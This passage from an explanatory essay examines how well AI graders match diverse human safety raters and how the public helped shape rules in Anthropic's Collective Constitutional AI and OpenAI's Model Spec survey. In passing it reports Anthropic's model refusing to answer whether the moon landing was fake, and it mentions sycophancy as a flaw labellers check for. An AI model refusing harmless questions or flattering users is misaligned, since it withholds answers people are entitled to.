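People still do some of this work, according to more recent accounts. Anthropic was still using workers from data platforms when it released Claude 4 in 2025. The contractors on OpenAI's Lily project look for problems such as sycophancy, which are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question. In June 2026, Coyne described AI feedback as a major new trend but called RLHF the dominant way to fine-tune a model on preferences. None of these accounts gives the share of harm judgments that people now make.

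### Whose safety ratings the graders match

In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared AI graders with people of different backgrounds. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B the 350 conversations in DICES, a dataset of safety ratings by a diverse group of Americans.

GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of 112 people who called each conversation unsafe. The median person's verdicts had a correlation of 0.51 with that share. But the average verdict of three randomly chosen people reached 0.72, so a developer would get closer to the whole group's view with three labellers than with GPT-4.

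GPT-4's disagreements with the majority also followed a pattern. It rated 27 conversations safe that most people considered unsafe, and in 17 of them the chatbot had given harmless-sounding advice on medical, legal, financial or personal matters. It rated 21 unsafe that most people considered safe, and in 15 of those the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a flattering stereotype, or had failed to condemn something hateful the user wrote. A developer might well agree with GPT-4 about the stereotypes, but it should make that choice knowing that most people disagreed.

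The researchers then compared GPT-4 with ten groups defined by race and gender. Its correlation with each group fell within the range expected from random grouping. That range was wide (0.44 to 0.64 for Latinx women), so the test could have missed a sizeable gap. How well people matched GPT-4 also varied about as much within each group as across the whole pool.

GPT-4 did badly at a task closer to what OpenAI had wanted from its labellers. Movva and colleagues asked it which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe, comparing White people with each of Black, Asian and Latinx people. Its answers had almost no correlation with the actual differences. Because each group was so small, some of those differences were due to chance, and even a perfect judge of the groups' real views would have had a correlation well below 1. People might not have done better than GPT-4, since the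 study didn't give them the same task.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash to label online comments for toxicity or offensiveness and emails for politeness. They gave each model three differently worded prompts and collected about 75,000 labels in all.

The best predictor of whether a model agreed with a person was how much people disagreed with each other about the text. This is partly because if nine people split five to four, no model can agree with more than five of them. The choice of model mattered less and the prompt even less, and no model was best on every dataset. Race, gender and education made little difference. On a scale where 50% meant no tendency to agree with one group over another, the results ranged from 46% to 55%. The models agreed slightly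 more with White people about offensiveness and politeness, but less with them in one of the toxicity datasets.

Brown and colleagues go too far in concluding from these results that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when models label data. They combined everyone who was not White into one group, so a model could have matched Asian people unusually well and Black people unusually badly without any overall gap. They also averaged over all the texts in each dataset, which could hide a large difference confined to comments about one religion. But they rightly credit AI graders with sparing people from reading hate speech.

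Developers have replaced most of the models in both studies since 2024, so newer graders may perform differently. A developer would need to test its own grader with enough people from each group and report results separately for the subjects on which groups differ.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

A developer could let the public write the rules, since the people who write them may now have the influence that labellers once had. Anthropic tried this with the Collective Intelligence Project. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because they relied on a survey company's demographic tools.

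The researchers also used a screening question to exclude people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed this would have little effect on the sample, citing a March 2023 survey in which 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT. But going by that figure, the filter could have excluded many people, who may also have to live with chatbots.

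Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own after 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and ideas that this kind of training could not put into practice, such as having the chatbot report crimes.

Software then divided the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and gave each statement a score:

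$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The group-aware consensus (GAC) formula multiplies together the share of each group that agrees with statement *s*. The lowest score among statements included in the constitution was about 0.723. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree, the statement scores 0.72 and just misses. If 85% and 86% agree, it scores 0.73 and gets in. If the first group is twice as large as the second, the rejected statement has more supporters overall than the accepted one.

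*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, but the score protects the smaller voting group more than a simple majority would. The score doesn't protect minorities that are spread across both groups. Suppose disabled people make up 5% of each group and all reject a statement that everyone else accepts. The statement scores 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 and goes into the constitution.

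Huang and colleagues kept enough statements to match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and reworded them as instructions. About half of the concepts in the two versions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on adapting to people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics. Paid raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but they rated Anthropic's model 22 Elo points higher for harmlessness, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while Anthropic's refused to answer.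 The public's emphasis on objectivity may explain this difference, but the researchers had no direct way to measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the models to resolve conflicts between principles, such as objectivity and kindness, rather than asking the public to decide.

### Testing OpenAI's rules on the public

OpenAI wrote rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec, and then asked people about them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. In a February 2025 update to the Spec, OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

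OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their views in their native language. Each person saw between five and 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree, and ranked four responses to each. OpenAI had three of the four responses written to represent different opinions, so participants had a more varied choice than a single model usually offers.

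A grader running on GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. This figure is an imperfect measure of their agreement with OpenAI's rules, because the grader had to interpret vague passages and had already learned from human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

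Disagreement could lead OpenAI to reconsider a rule, unlike in the InstructGPT screening test. OpenAI used a reasoning model to look for patterns in the disagreements and propose changes to the Spec, and a researcher separately did the same by reading participants' views. Only the researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up indirect signs that someone was suicidal. But no researcher could read every view if many more people took part.

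OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible. It gave good reasons for not simply following the rankings. For example, someone comparing two pieces of erotica may not be thinking about children's safety or users' emotional dependence. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood them. On Coyne's accounts, participants gave OpenAI evidence about what people want, but the company kept the authority to decide.
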